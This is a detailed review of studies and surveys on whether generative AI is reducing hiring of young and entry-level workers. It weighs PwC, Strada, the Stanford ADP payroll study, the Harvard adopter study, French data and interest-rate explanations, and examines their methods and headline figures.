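PwC analysed more than a billion online job advertisements from six continents and sorted occupations by their exposure to AI, then by which of their tasks AI can do. In "professionalised" jobs, 22% of those advertised, AI does the simpler tasks and leaves people the expert ones. A recruiter no longer has to screen CVs and can spend more time negotiating contracts. In "democratised" jobs, 52% of the total, AI does the more expert tasks, so an inventory clerk stops managing the inventory and mostly moves stock. The remaining 26%, such as chefs and mechanics, have little exposure to AI.

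Between 2018 and 2025, advertisements for professionalised jobs grew by 39% and those for democratised jobs by 17%. Because both grew, PwC concludes that the data do not support fears of an AI "jobs apocalypse". It also found that staff numbers rose from their 2018 level by 52% at companies in the most AI-exposed sectors and by 36% at those in the least exposed. PwC notes that this comparison covers only larger companies that survived the whole period. The comparison also uses the AI exposure of a company's sector rather than the company's actual use of AI.

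It isn't obvious which of the two kinds of job is better for beginners. A democratised job needs less expertise, so it should be easier for a newcomer to get. Advertisements for childcare services managers, an occupation PwC counts as democratised, have more than doubled since 2019, though pay has risen by only 8%. But PwC also counts software developers as democratised, and junior developers do not seem to be finding work easily.

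PwC measured entry-level jobs by counting advertisements in Canada, Singapore, the UK and the US that ask for no more than two years' experience. About 73% of all postings in the sample are American. The number of entry-level advertisements has been flat in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI and has grown in the other three quarters. PwC warns that other shocks, or the nature of the exposed occupations, may have contributed to the difference. The flat numbers are consistent with the claim that junior jobs are not disappearing, but if more beginners look for work in these occupations, they will have to compete for the same number of openings.

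### Seniorised roles

PwC's most encouraging result for juniors concerns the quarter of US occupations most exposed to AI. PwC calls a junior role "seniorised" when its advertisements ask for skills formerly expected of experienced staff, such as people management or mentoring. In these occupations, entry-level advertisements for seniorised roles grew by 35% between 2019 and 2025, while those for other junior roles fell by 10%.

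PwC's full report shows that, among entry-level roles exposed to AI, those requiring senior skills (seniorised roles) grew while the rest declined. Its press release, *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026), is less clear. It says that AI-exposed entry-level roles are seven times more likely to require senior skills, that "these roles" grew by 35%, and that other entry-level roles declined, which could be read to mean that exposure to AI is good for junior jobs in general. If total advertisements for exposed entry-level roles were flat in the US too, seniorised roles would have made up about 22% of them in 2019 and 30% in 2025, so most exposed junior roles would still be in the shrinking category.

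According to PwC UK's *2026 AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), the "seven times" figure comes from an analysis of 2.4 million US entry-level roles. In the full report, traditionally senior capabilities account for 52% of the new skills required in the most exposed entry-level jobs and 7% in the least exposed. The ratio of these shares is 7.4, which is very probably the source of the claim. If so, the figure compares the make-up of the new skills, and does not mean that a junior job advertisement in an exposed occupation is seven times as likely to require leadership.

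To identify seniorised roles, PwC applies three tests:

- A skill is traditionally senior if, among occupations with similar exposure, it had more than 50 mentions in advertisements for experienced staff in 2019 and at most five in entry-level ones.
- A skill is new to an occupation if it had more than ten mentions in that occupation's entry-level advertisements in 2025 and at most five in 2019.
- An entry-level posting is seniorised if it contains at least ten mentions of a skill that is both new and traditionally senior.

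The third test can hardly apply to single advertisements, because few employers mention the same skill ten times. If it did, there would also have been almost no seniorised advertisements in 2019, when by definition these skills were nearly absent from junior posts, and their number would since have grown by far more than 35%. Presumably PwC classified whole occupations and then counted all their entry-level advertisements.

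In that case, part of the 35% could be a product of the method, because the thresholds are numbers of mentions rather than shares of advertisements. For example, an occupation might have had 4,000 junior advertisements in 2019, four of which mentioned mentoring. If the number of advertisements tripled by 2025 and the same share mentioned mentoring, there would be 12 mentions, and mentoring would count as a new skill. If the number of advertisements fell to 3,600 instead, there would still be about four mentions, and mentoring would not count. Growing occupations would therefore be more likely to look seniorised even if employers had not changed what they ask for. It is hard to say how much this matters, but PwC could find out by repeating the count with percentages.

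Even without that problem, the result would not show that adding senior skills to a job saves it. Employers may be adding more requirements in occupations that were growing anyway.

### Who gets a job that asks for senior skills

The skills on PwC's list include motivational leadership, people management and stakeholder management. Few people applying for their first job have managed anyone. Employers don't always require every skill they advertise for, and one may accept a graduate who ran a student society. But an applicant with two years in a similar post, who also counts as entry-level in PwC's data, will usually have better examples to give at the interview. The number of seniorised roles could therefore grow while complete beginners got fewer of them. Separate figures for advertisements that ask for no experience would help to show whether this is happening.

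A ranking exercise in Strada's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era* suggests that beginners have reason to worry. Strada asked employers which of seven recent graduate profiles they would rather hire. Employers preferred the candidate with work experience in a similar role, followed by one with an internship in the same industry. They ranked the candidate with perfect grades, academic awards and no work history last. Employers have probably always preferred experience, so AI may not be the cause. But if AI removes the simple tasks that made inexperienced recruits useful, this preference will matter more. Andrew Hanson, who wrote the study, said in the webinar that the first rung of the career ladder "is being rebuilt at a higher level", which would make it harder to reach.

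Juniors who already have jobs are fairly positive about AI. *How AI is changing early careers* (Brown, 2026) presents a PwC survey of 9,394 entry-level employees in 48 economies, in which 47% were curious about AI's impact on their work, 38% were excited and 29% were worried. The survey left out people who had failed to get an entry-level job, and they might have answered differently.

### Strada's survey of US employers

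The optimists' best survey evidence comes from Strada. It surveyed 1,498 executives and senior talent leaders at US organisations that hire entry-level staff, according to Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's *Research* (2026). They answered in March 2026, and Strada weighted the results by industry, size and region to represent employers with at least five employees. The survey defined entry-level jobs as those requiring three or fewer years of relevant experience, so it too counted some people well past their first job.

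Strada asked employers how AI tools had affected their number of entry-level hires in 2025 and how they would affect it in 2026. Among the roughly nine in ten employers that had at least explored AI, 46% said it had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said it had decreased it. For 2026, 46% expected an increase and 17% a decrease. Most of the increases were "moderate", and only 11% of employers chose "significant" in either year.

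These answers are about AI's effect on hiring, so an employer could truthfully say AI had increased its hiring even if poor sales had reduced the total. The Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) instead describes the 46% as employers reporting an overall increase in entry-level hiring. Respondents may also have understood the question in different ways. A manager whose AI software sorts applications might say AI had increased hiring because it helped fill vacancies faster.

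The weighting makes the sample more representative of employers, but not of jobs. Most employers are small, and each answer counts the same, as in Talogy's survey, so a ten-person company that hired one extra junior offsets a bank that cancelled a graduate intake of 500. This could partly explain why the results differ from surveys of large companies, such as Gartner's, in which employers reported stopping junior hiring because of AI.

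Employers that named AI as a reason for change mostly thought it would help entry-level hiring. Among all employers that expected at least one factor to increase this hiring significantly, 27% named greater use of AI as the most important one. Among those that expected a significant negative influence, 16% named AI and 33% named economic conditions. Strada also found that employers that had integrated AI more thoroughly were more likely to report that it was increasing junior hiring. AI may have helped these companies grow, or growing companies may have had more money for both AI and recruits.

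Fuller called the findings a pleasant surprise but "early-innings" results. He pointed out that large companies account for much of the AI adoption so far and mostly use it in a few functions, such as marketing and IT. The effects could be quite different when AI spreads to the rest of a company.

British evidence gives some support to Fuller's caution. A British Chambers of Commerce study, described in *Major jump in tech adoption* from the University of Essex's Institute for Social and Economic Research (ISER), found that 95% of small and medium-sized firms using AI had seen no effect on the size of their workforce over the past year. Most firms (86%) also said job roles had not changed, so the figures give little support to either the view that AI is changing jobs or the view that it is eliminating them. But about one firm in ten had AI systems built for its own operations, and these firms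 were three times more likely to have restructured job roles. ISER reports that roughly one in five of them had reduced staff as a direct result of AI, compared with 3% of firms that used only generic tools such as ChatGPT. Strada's survey linked deeper use of AI to more junior hiring, while the British study linked it to both changed jobs and staff cuts, though these were cuts to staff of all levels.

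The Strada survey is more convincing on the content of junior work, because managers can observe it directly. About 42% of employers said AI had increased the analysis and judgement expected of juniors, and 41% said it had reduced routine or administrative tasks. Only 20% reported no meaningful change, and only 9% did in the technology sector. A third of employers also reported fewer foundational or skill-building tasks. Some junior jobs are evidently becoming both more demanding and less useful as training.

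### Forecasts of new roles

In June 2026 Cognizant and the education company Pearson published a survey with a still more hopeful headline. They surveyed 750 HR professionals in the US, the UK and India, all at director level or above in companies with at least 1,000 employees. Cognizant's *Adapting roles for an AI workforce* (2026) reports that 94% expected AI to create entirely new entry-level roles. According to CIO Dive, the question covered the next five years.

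This forecast is easy to agree with, because one new job title in five years would be enough, even if the company had abolished ten others. It also doesn't show how many people would hold the new jobs. The finding that 85% still considered entry-level positions essential is more informative. On average, respondents thought that AI already completes about a third of entry-level tasks, and 96% expected juniors to spend much of their time supervising AI within five years. Cognizant compares future juniors to air traffic controllers, because they would check what AI systems produce and deal with unusual cases. The comparison is odd for a first job, since air traffic controllers need long training before they can work alone. Both sponsors sell training, and the report recommends Cognizant's learning product.

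CodeYourFuture, a British non-profit that trains people for technology jobs, asked UK firms about their plans for software developers over the next two years. In November 2026, The Global Recruiter's *Tech "Job-pocalypse" Exaggerated says CodeYourFuture* reported that 48% planned to employ more developers and 38% planned to keep the same number. Another 7% had frozen hiring and 4% planned cuts. The firms have a reason to want more people, because 71% said that AI writes code faster than their teams can understand it. In addition, 64% expected a wave of "AI regret" in which companies rehire engineers.

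The headcount question covered all developers, so the 48% could include firms that plan to hire only experienced ones. Engineers who can repair code that nobody understands are more likely to be experienced. LeadDev, a company that runs events and publications for software managers, surveyed 591 engineering leaders for *The AI Impact Report 2026* (2026), and 62% expected fewer junior engineers to be hired. Both surveys could be right if developer teams grow but include fewer juniors. British advertisements for programmers already favour senior staff, with four senior posts for every junior one, according to *Decline in UK tech job adverts threatens young talent pipeline*, a study by NFER, an education research charity.

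### IBM's plan to triple junior hiring

In February 2026 Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's chief HR officer, told a conference in New York that the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the US that year. The plan included software developers and what LaMoreaux called "all these jobs we're being told AI can do". According to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026), LaMoreaux said AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years ago, so IBM had to rewrite them.

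Under the new job descriptions, junior software engineers spend less time on routine coding and more time with customers. Junior HR staff step in when a chatbot needs help instead of answering every question themselves. IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs* adds that juniors now check AI output for quality and bias, and that developers work with clients much earlier. These changes are more specific than those most companies have described, and they closely match the optimists' theory.

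LaMoreaux, however, justified IBM's plan with much the same concerns that the pessimists raise about a future shortage of mid-level managers and the higher cost of recruiting them from competitors. LaMoreaux added that outside recruits take longer to get used to a company's systems and culture. IBM's plan is thus partly meant to guard against the shortage that Talogy's respondents fear, and LaMoreaux urged other HR leaders to make the business case for it because the benefits "may not seem so obvious" to their bosses.

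IBM declined to disclose how many people it would hire, according to PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles*, so tripling could mean an increase from 200 recruits to 600 or from 2,000 to 6,000. As of December 2026 it is unclear whether IBM has kept its promise, and checking would require hiring figures for both 2025 and 2026. If the 2025 intake was unusually small, tripling it might only restore an earlier level.

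IBM was also cutting jobs shortly before the announcement. In October 2025 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the company would probably hire more graduates over the next 12 months than it had in the past few years. About a week later, IBM said it would cut thousands of workers by the end of the year. A spokesperson told *Fortune* that new hiring would leave the US headcount roughly flat, as Fore reports. If a company triples its junior intake and its headcount stays flat, more of its existing staff must leave. That may help beginners and even the leadership pipeline, but it would not show that AI was creating jobs overall.

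IBM cites a survey by the advisory firm Teneo in which 67% of CEOs worldwide said AI was increasing entry-level headcount. In PwC's CEO survey, 49% expected AI to reduce junior hiring over the next three years, and only 12% expected it to reduce senior hiring. Both results could be true if many CEOs are hiring more juniors now and expect to hire fewer later, but it seems at least as likely that the surveys had different respondents or differently worded questions.

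Other companies have made smaller or vaguer promises. The file-sharing company Dropbox plans to expand its internship and graduate programmes by 25%, because its head of HR thinks young recruits are far better with AI than their older colleagues. IBM reports that McKinsey planned to increase its North American hiring by 12% in 2026, but this figure is for hiring in general rather than for juniors.

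Cognizant said in 2025 that it was hiring more school graduates than ever. Kumar expects a "broader and shorter" pyramid, with more juniors at the bottom and a faster route to expertise, rather than the diamond Seramount predicts. That is plausible for Cognizant, which sells its employees' work to other companies and can take on more projects if AI makes that work cheaper. A company's own accounts department has less to gain, since the company needs only one set of accounts.

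## Studies that find AI reducing the employment of young workers

Surveys and company announcements record what employers believe or intend, while payrolls, employment contracts and online résumés record who got a job. Since August 2025, economists have used these job records to compare young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work with those in occupations where it can do little. The two best-known studies, from Stanford and Harvard, find that junior employment has fallen behind where AI matters most, starting at about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In both studies, this is mainly because employers are hiring fewer beginners, not because more beginners are leaving. It is harder to establish whether AI is the cause, and the researchers are much more cautious about this than many people who quote them.

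### How the comparison works

To estimate AI's effect on young workers' employment, economists use a difference-in-differences comparison. They take the change in employment in one group and subtract the change in another that went through the same economy but had less to do with AI. A simple count of young workers before and after November 2022 could not separate the effect of AI from other changes, because interest rates had just risen and the hiring boom that followed the pandemic was ending.

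These studies start by scoring each occupation's exposure to AI. Many use ratings published in 2024 by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who used the AI model GPT-4 to rate how far language models could take over the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Researchers then rank the occupations by score and divide them into five groups, or quintiles. A study of firms can instead look for signs that a firm has adopted AI. This bears more directly on whether AI reduces young workers' employment, but few firms publish what AI they use.

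The next step is to compare young workers with older ones. Suppose the number of young accountants falls by 5% over three years while the number of young electricians grows by 5%. AI may be doing the junior accountants' work, or accounting firms may be having a few bad years. Comparing older accountants with older electricians helps to distinguish these explanations. If older accountants have fallen behind by just as much, the whole profession is probably struggling. If they have kept up, something is holding back young accountants in particular, which could be AI or a general reluctance to train people.

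Trouble at a single employer can mislead too. A bank that loses money may freeze hiring, and if it employs many young people in exposed jobs, the freeze will look like an effect of AI. With payroll data, researchers can compare exposed and less exposed jobs inside the same firm in the same month. The Stanford version of this calculation has roughly the form

log N(f, q, t) = a(f, t) + b(f, q) + c(q, t),

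where N is the expected number of young workers in firm f, exposure quintile q and month t. The term a(f, t) absorbs whatever happened to the whole firm that month, and b(f, q) absorbs the firm's usual mix of jobs. What remains, c(q, t), is the movement that each exposure group shares across firms. It can still contain things other than AI, because a shock that hits the same occupations in every firm survives the subtraction.

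### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for more than 26 million workers in the US. The first version came out in August 2025 and the latest in August 2026. The study covers firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with a total of between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month.

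Total employment in these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. This growth explains the first half of the title of their post about the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). The second half refers to workers aged 22 to 25, whose number fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations but rose by about 10% in the other three. The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

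The headline figure of 19% comes from dividing one change by the other:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19.

Young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% below the level it would have reached if it had grown as fast as in other jobs. It has not fallen by 19%. Very different situations can produce the same gap. The three cases below all start with 100 young workers in each kind of job. The first two are invented, and the third uses the growth rates from the ADP records.

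| Case | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Change in total | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs shrink, the others stay level | 100 → 81 | 100 → 100 | −19 | 19% |
| Exposed jobs stay level, the others grow | 100 → 100 | 100 → 123 | +23 | 19% |
| Exposed jobs shrink, the others grow | 100 → 89 | 100 → 110 | −1 | 19% |

A relative gap can also count the same people twice. If 100 young workers were due to start in exposed jobs and 100 in less exposed ones, and ten of the first group took less exposed jobs instead, the groups would number 90 and 110. The exposed group would be 18% smaller, although all 200 people had work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between exposure groups, but that measure doesn't count a graduate who gives up on programming and starts out as an electrician.

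In the actual sample, gains in less exposed jobs did not quite offset losses in more exposed ones. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2%, while employment grew in every older age group. The shift between occupations would matter for the supply of leaders even if total employment had held steady, because an accounting firm that needs managers in ten years can't fill those jobs with electricians.

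### Where the gap comes from

Since 2022, both hiring and departures have slowed in the ADP firms, at all ages. Departure rates fell at least as much among young people in the most exposed jobs as among those in the least exposed jobs, so departures cannot explain the employment gap between the two groups. The researchers trace the gap to hiring, which diverged between the groups after 2022. Such a change is easy to overlook because the employer has no layoffs to announce and the people who lose out never worked there.

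The pattern also varies with how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations using Anthropic's index of conversations with Claude, which separates those in which users hand over a task from those in which Claude helps them do it. In occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. This association weakened steadily with age and almost vanished for workers over 40. Using Claude for help with tasks had no clear association with young people's employment and a small positive one with the employment of workers over 40.

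This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because most other explanations give no reason why the damage should follow the way people use a chatbot. It does depend on the customers of one AI company and on Claude's own classification of their conversations. Usage by state points the same way. Employment of young people in the most exposed quintile fell most, by about 19%, in the states with the heaviest use of Claude. (That 19% is an actual fall, and matches the headline gap by coincidence.)

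The researchers suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice and mentoring. Employment of young people has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced people has grown faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. If the researchers are right, employers increasingly want people who already have the practice and are less willing to hire those who still need it. But the slower growth for young people is no longer statistically significant once the researchers control for how many people in each occupation have degrees.

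Base salaries, including the starting salaries of young recruits, followed similar paths in jobs more and less exposed to AI. But ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of earnings in some of the most exposed occupations, so employers may have adjusted pay in ways these figures don't include.

### From 13% to 19%

The first version of the study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) became known for a relative decline of 13%. They raised the figure to 16% in November 2025 and to 19% in August 2026. The last figure is not comparable with the first two, which came from regressions that removed shocks to individual firms. The 19% is the simple comparison described above. By that measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four percentage points.

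The paper favours the simple measure because it requires no modelling choices. That is a fair reason, but the change of method has a drawback, because the comparison within firms was a good answer to anyone who suspected that young people in exposed jobs happened to work for companies in difficulty. After improvements to the data, the within-firm estimates still point in the same direction, but the paper acknowledges that they have become more sensitive to the details of the calculation.

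They also report that the gap shrinks when they take education into account. Without adjustment, young people's employment grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the difference to 9 points. In a second sample of firms, the same adjustment reduces it from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

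Neither estimate is clearly better. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and no occupation in the least exposed quintile has a graduate share above 35%. If recent graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as what they missed during the pandemic, the unadjusted estimate overstates AI's effect. But if AI hurts them because it can do what a degree teaches, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The researchers treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, which seems reasonable.

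A larger concern is that the ADP firms may not resemble the rest of the country. ADP's clients in the sample are mostly larger companies, with more than the usual share of exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. The two sources nearly agree in professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed occupations. Revisions to the survey's population weights may explain some of the difference.

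So the result looks solid for the kind of office where most of the worried HR leaders work, but it would be unwise to apply the 19% to all young Americans. The paper describes its facts as early indicators and says that it does not estimate the causal effect of AI. It also notes that exposed and less exposed occupations were already following different trends before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, though the gap has since grown well beyond its pre-pandemic level.

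### Firms that recruit people to install AI

An exposure score shows what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a given employer uses it. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), the Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger tried to identify the employers that use AI. They used LinkedIn résumés and nearly 200 million job advertisements, collected by the data company Revelio Labs. The paper's latest version, from May 2026, covers about 281,000 US firms, with data through March 2025.

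They looked for firms that advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. A keyword search for terms such as "ChatGPT" or "large language model" found about 603,000 advertisements. A language model then read these and picked out the roughly 132,000 that were for integrators, excluding those that only mentioned AI. Any firm with at least one such advertisement counted as an adopter. The 10,433 adopters made up less than 4% of the firms but had 16% of the jobs, because they averaged 546 employees while non-adopters averaged 108.

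To check the method, Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at how employees describe their jobs on LinkedIn. Mentions of generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 at other firms, so the job advertisements seem to identify firms where people work with it more.

Revelio assigns each position a seniority level based on the job, the person's work history and their age. Junior employment at adopters and non-adopters followed parallel paths from 2015 to 2022. It began to decline at the adopters in the first quarter of 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the non-adopters. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopters for years and continued to. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm and quarter, which removes the effect of any shock to the firm as a whole, also gave a decline of about 9%. Junior employment at the non-adopters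 stayed fairly level, so the relative decline at the adopters is close to the actual decline, which is not true of Stanford's 19%.

The timing is puzzling because most adopters placed their first integrator advertisement well after the decline had begun. Only about 30 firms a month did so before 2023. A firm that first looked in 2024 for somebody to install AI can't have been using it to do juniors' work in early 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped filling posts they expected AI to take over, because slowing recruitment is cheaper than dismissing people later. They add that the decline may be temporary if those employers expected too much of AI.

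A second test tracks junior employment at each firm relative to the date of its first integrator advertisement. Junior employment was flat for the eight quarters before that date, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This timing fits an effect of AI better than a general shock in 2023. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that firms cut back in advance, unless the early adopters account for most of the first drop.

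The study also bears on the optimists' claim that junior jobs are moving up to harder work. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched the advertisements of 1,000 firms to standard descriptions of tasks. At firms that had adopted AI, the tasks most exposed to it became rarer in junior advertisements but not in senior ones, though the junior estimate is imprecise. The researchers found no sign that tasks typical of senior jobs were replacing them in junior advertisements. PwC reported growing demand for senior skills in junior jobs exposed to AI, but it counted the skills that advertisements mention, and an employer can ask a junior for "stakeholder management" without handing over any of a manager's tasks.

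Most of the decline comes from reduced hiring. Relative to non-adopters and to earlier years, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter from 2023 and lost 1.1 fewer. Promotions out of junior posts became very slightly more common. The decline was largest for graduates of middle-ranking universities and smaller for those from the most and least prestigious ones.

Hosseini and Lichtinger warn that adopters differ from other firms in size and industry, so unmeasured differences may explain part of the result. Their method also misses "silent" adoption, in which staff use AI tools but the firm hired no one to install them. This probably makes the estimate too small, because some firms that use AI end up in the comparison group. A 9% decline at adopters also does not mean the economy has 9% fewer junior jobs, since people the adopters turn away may find work elsewhere.

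### The claim that hiring fell "80% per quarter"

The World Economic Forum article that predicted a "leadership wall" within five years also cites this research. Carina Cortez, who wrote it, is chief people officer at the HR software company Cornerstone OnDemand and writes in a personal capacity, not for the Forum. Cortez states in *The AI-related leadership crisis that's only five years away* that at organisations adopting generative AI, junior staff numbers have fallen by 9% and recruitment for entry-level jobs has been "dipping 80% per quarter" since 2023.

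A literal 80% fall in hiring every quarter is impossible, since a firm that hired 5,000 juniors a quarter would be hiring eight a year later. The 80% does come from Hosseini and Lichtinger, who divide the 4.0 missing hires per quarter by an earlier average of 5.06. "Per quarter" refers to the number of hires, and the 80% is a single drop to a lower level.

Even a single drop of 80% is probably far too large. According to the paper's descriptive figures, the average adopter hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them (about 15) juniors. The average for all firms, most of them small non-adopters, was nearer five juniors. The 5.06 therefore looks like the average for all firms, which is the wrong base for measuring a change at adopters. Measured against 15, four fewer hires is a reduction of about 27%.

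The size of the decline in junior employment supports the lower figure. An average adopter had about 226 juniors. Four fewer hires and 1.1 fewer departures each quarter would reduce that number by about three a quarter, or 8% in six quarters, close to the 9% that the researchers found. If hiring had fallen by 80% from 15, the firm would have lost nearly 30% of its juniors in that time. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) cites an earlier version of the study for a 22% cut in early-career hiring, which is also much lower than 80%. A hiring reduction of around a quarter would still be serious for a company that promotes its managers from within.

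### Permanent contracts in France and evidence from other countries

In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, economists writing for the French central bank, reported a similar pattern in *Generative AI*. They found that since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in the occupations where generative AI can most easily do the tasks or help with them. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) gives a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations.

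Contract terminations also declined. Total employment at firms that report using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Hiring can fall without shrinking the workforce if fewer people leave. For example, an office with 100 staff might lose 20 people and hire 20 each year. If both numbers fall to 12, the office stays the same size, but someone looking for a first permanent job finds 40% fewer openings.

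A fall in hiring does not by itself show an effect of AI, because a firm has fewer posts to fill when fewer people leave. The evidence for AI's role in the French data is that young people's hiring fell more in the exposed occupations. Bergeaud and colleagues conclude only that the first changes appear in hires and departures more than in any discernible loss of jobs. The hiring result also covers only permanent contracts, so young people may have found temporary ones instead.

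Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a Swedish study, Lodefalk and colleagues (2026), with a design close to Stanford's. It compared occupations within the same employers and found that, since the release of ChatGPT, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 5.5% in highly exposed occupations relative to the rest, while employment of people over 50 had risen slightly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a study in Britain found that highly exposed firms had slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions. Gizmodo's *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs* describes an Irish government report that also found employers were adjusting by hiring less rather than by cutting existing jobs. The direction is the same in each country, but the Swedish estimate is less than a third of the American one. Researchers in Denmark found no such decline at workplaces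 that had adopted AI.

### Missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the US labour market, has looked at office work as a whole. Its *Axios Macro* (February 2026) described job losses since late 2022 in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, even though output in these sectors was growing. It listed several causes, including the correction of pandemic over-hiring, leaner operations, and automation with AI and other tools.

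In November the institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. More than half of the shortfall therefore consists of jobs that the trend predicted but that did not exist in April 2023 either. As with the 19%, the size of the shortfall depends on the comparison, and a trend from a long period of growth in office work is a high baseline.

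The figures cover workers of all ages, so they can't show on their own that beginners have suffered most. But the report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which is consistent with the payroll and résumé studies. A hiring slowdown affects people without a job more than people who have one. The report names AI only as a possible cause.

The fall of 700,000 contrasts with the ADP records, in which even the most exposed occupations grew. This may be partly because Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed only firms that stayed in the data throughout, and such firms grow faster than average. White-collar jobs and AI-exposed occupations also overlap only partly.

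### Young software developers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that early-career employment has declined substantially in exposed occupations, including software and customer support. Their overall result does not depend on software, the occupation people usually have in mind when they talk about AI and junior jobs, because the estimate hardly changes when they leave out all computer occupations.

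In a note for the French statistics office Insee, Adjerad and Vermersch (2026) observed that employment in computer programming had begun to fall over the previous two years in both France and the US. The industry's output was rising, so a shortage of business is not the obvious explanation. The decline appears to have fallen mostly on young entrants in both countries. Rising output with fewer people is what one would expect if AI makes programmers more productive, but it could also happen when companies cut staff they had hired in a boom.

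Job listings for developers can rise while employment of young developers falls, because the new listings may ask for experienced people, as most British ones do. Listings are also a less reliable measure of hiring than payroll records, which count only people who started work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more vacancies with less intention of filling them.

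*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a contrary finding by Baird and colleagues, who link the adoption of Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Firms that buy a coding assistant may be growing anyway, which could explain the extra hiring. Similarly, firms that advertise for an AI integrator and then hire fewer juniors may be shrinking anyway.

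## The case that AI is not the main cause of weak junior hiring

Many economists accept that young people are struggling to get office jobs but doubt that AI is the main reason. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and technology companies ended a hiring boom the same year. Both changes came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their later effects are easy to mistake for effects of AI in a comparison that starts that month.

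The sceptics include two economists at Google, the Yale Budget Lab (a policy research centre) and researchers at Statistics Canada. Some sceptics think AI has had no measurable effect so far, while others think the effect has been small. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management blames a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, in which employers recruit and dismiss few people. According to Fortune (2026), Slok asked in June "where is the AI jobs crisis?"

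### Higher interest rates and a hiring freeze

In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet make the most detailed case that higher interest rates explain weak junior hiring. Both work for Google, which sells AI and presumably doesn't want it blamed, but others can check their argument against the data. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). When borrowing is expensive, companies postpone projects that will take years to pay off and don't hire the people who would have worked on them.

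Iscenko and Curto Millet analysed 238 million US job advertisements. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, vacancies peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply during the rest of the year. About 38% of workers in these occupations work in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% of workers in the least exposed fifth. The economists consider these sectors especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Vacancies in exposed occupations also fell further than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

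A general hiring freeze can look as if it were aimed at beginners. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. Iscenko and Curto Millet also found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, and that the junior ones stabilised sooner.

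This arithmetic explains the fall in 2023 better than the gap in 2026. Nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 was 22 or younger when ChatGPT came out, so a short hiring freeze in 2022 and 2023 would now mostly affect people over 25. The explanation works only if hiring has stayed low. If it is right, hiring should also recover as borrowing becomes cheaper. The Fed began cutting rates in September 2024, but the gap in the Stanford payroll study kept growing, though borrowing in 2025 still cost far more than in 2021.

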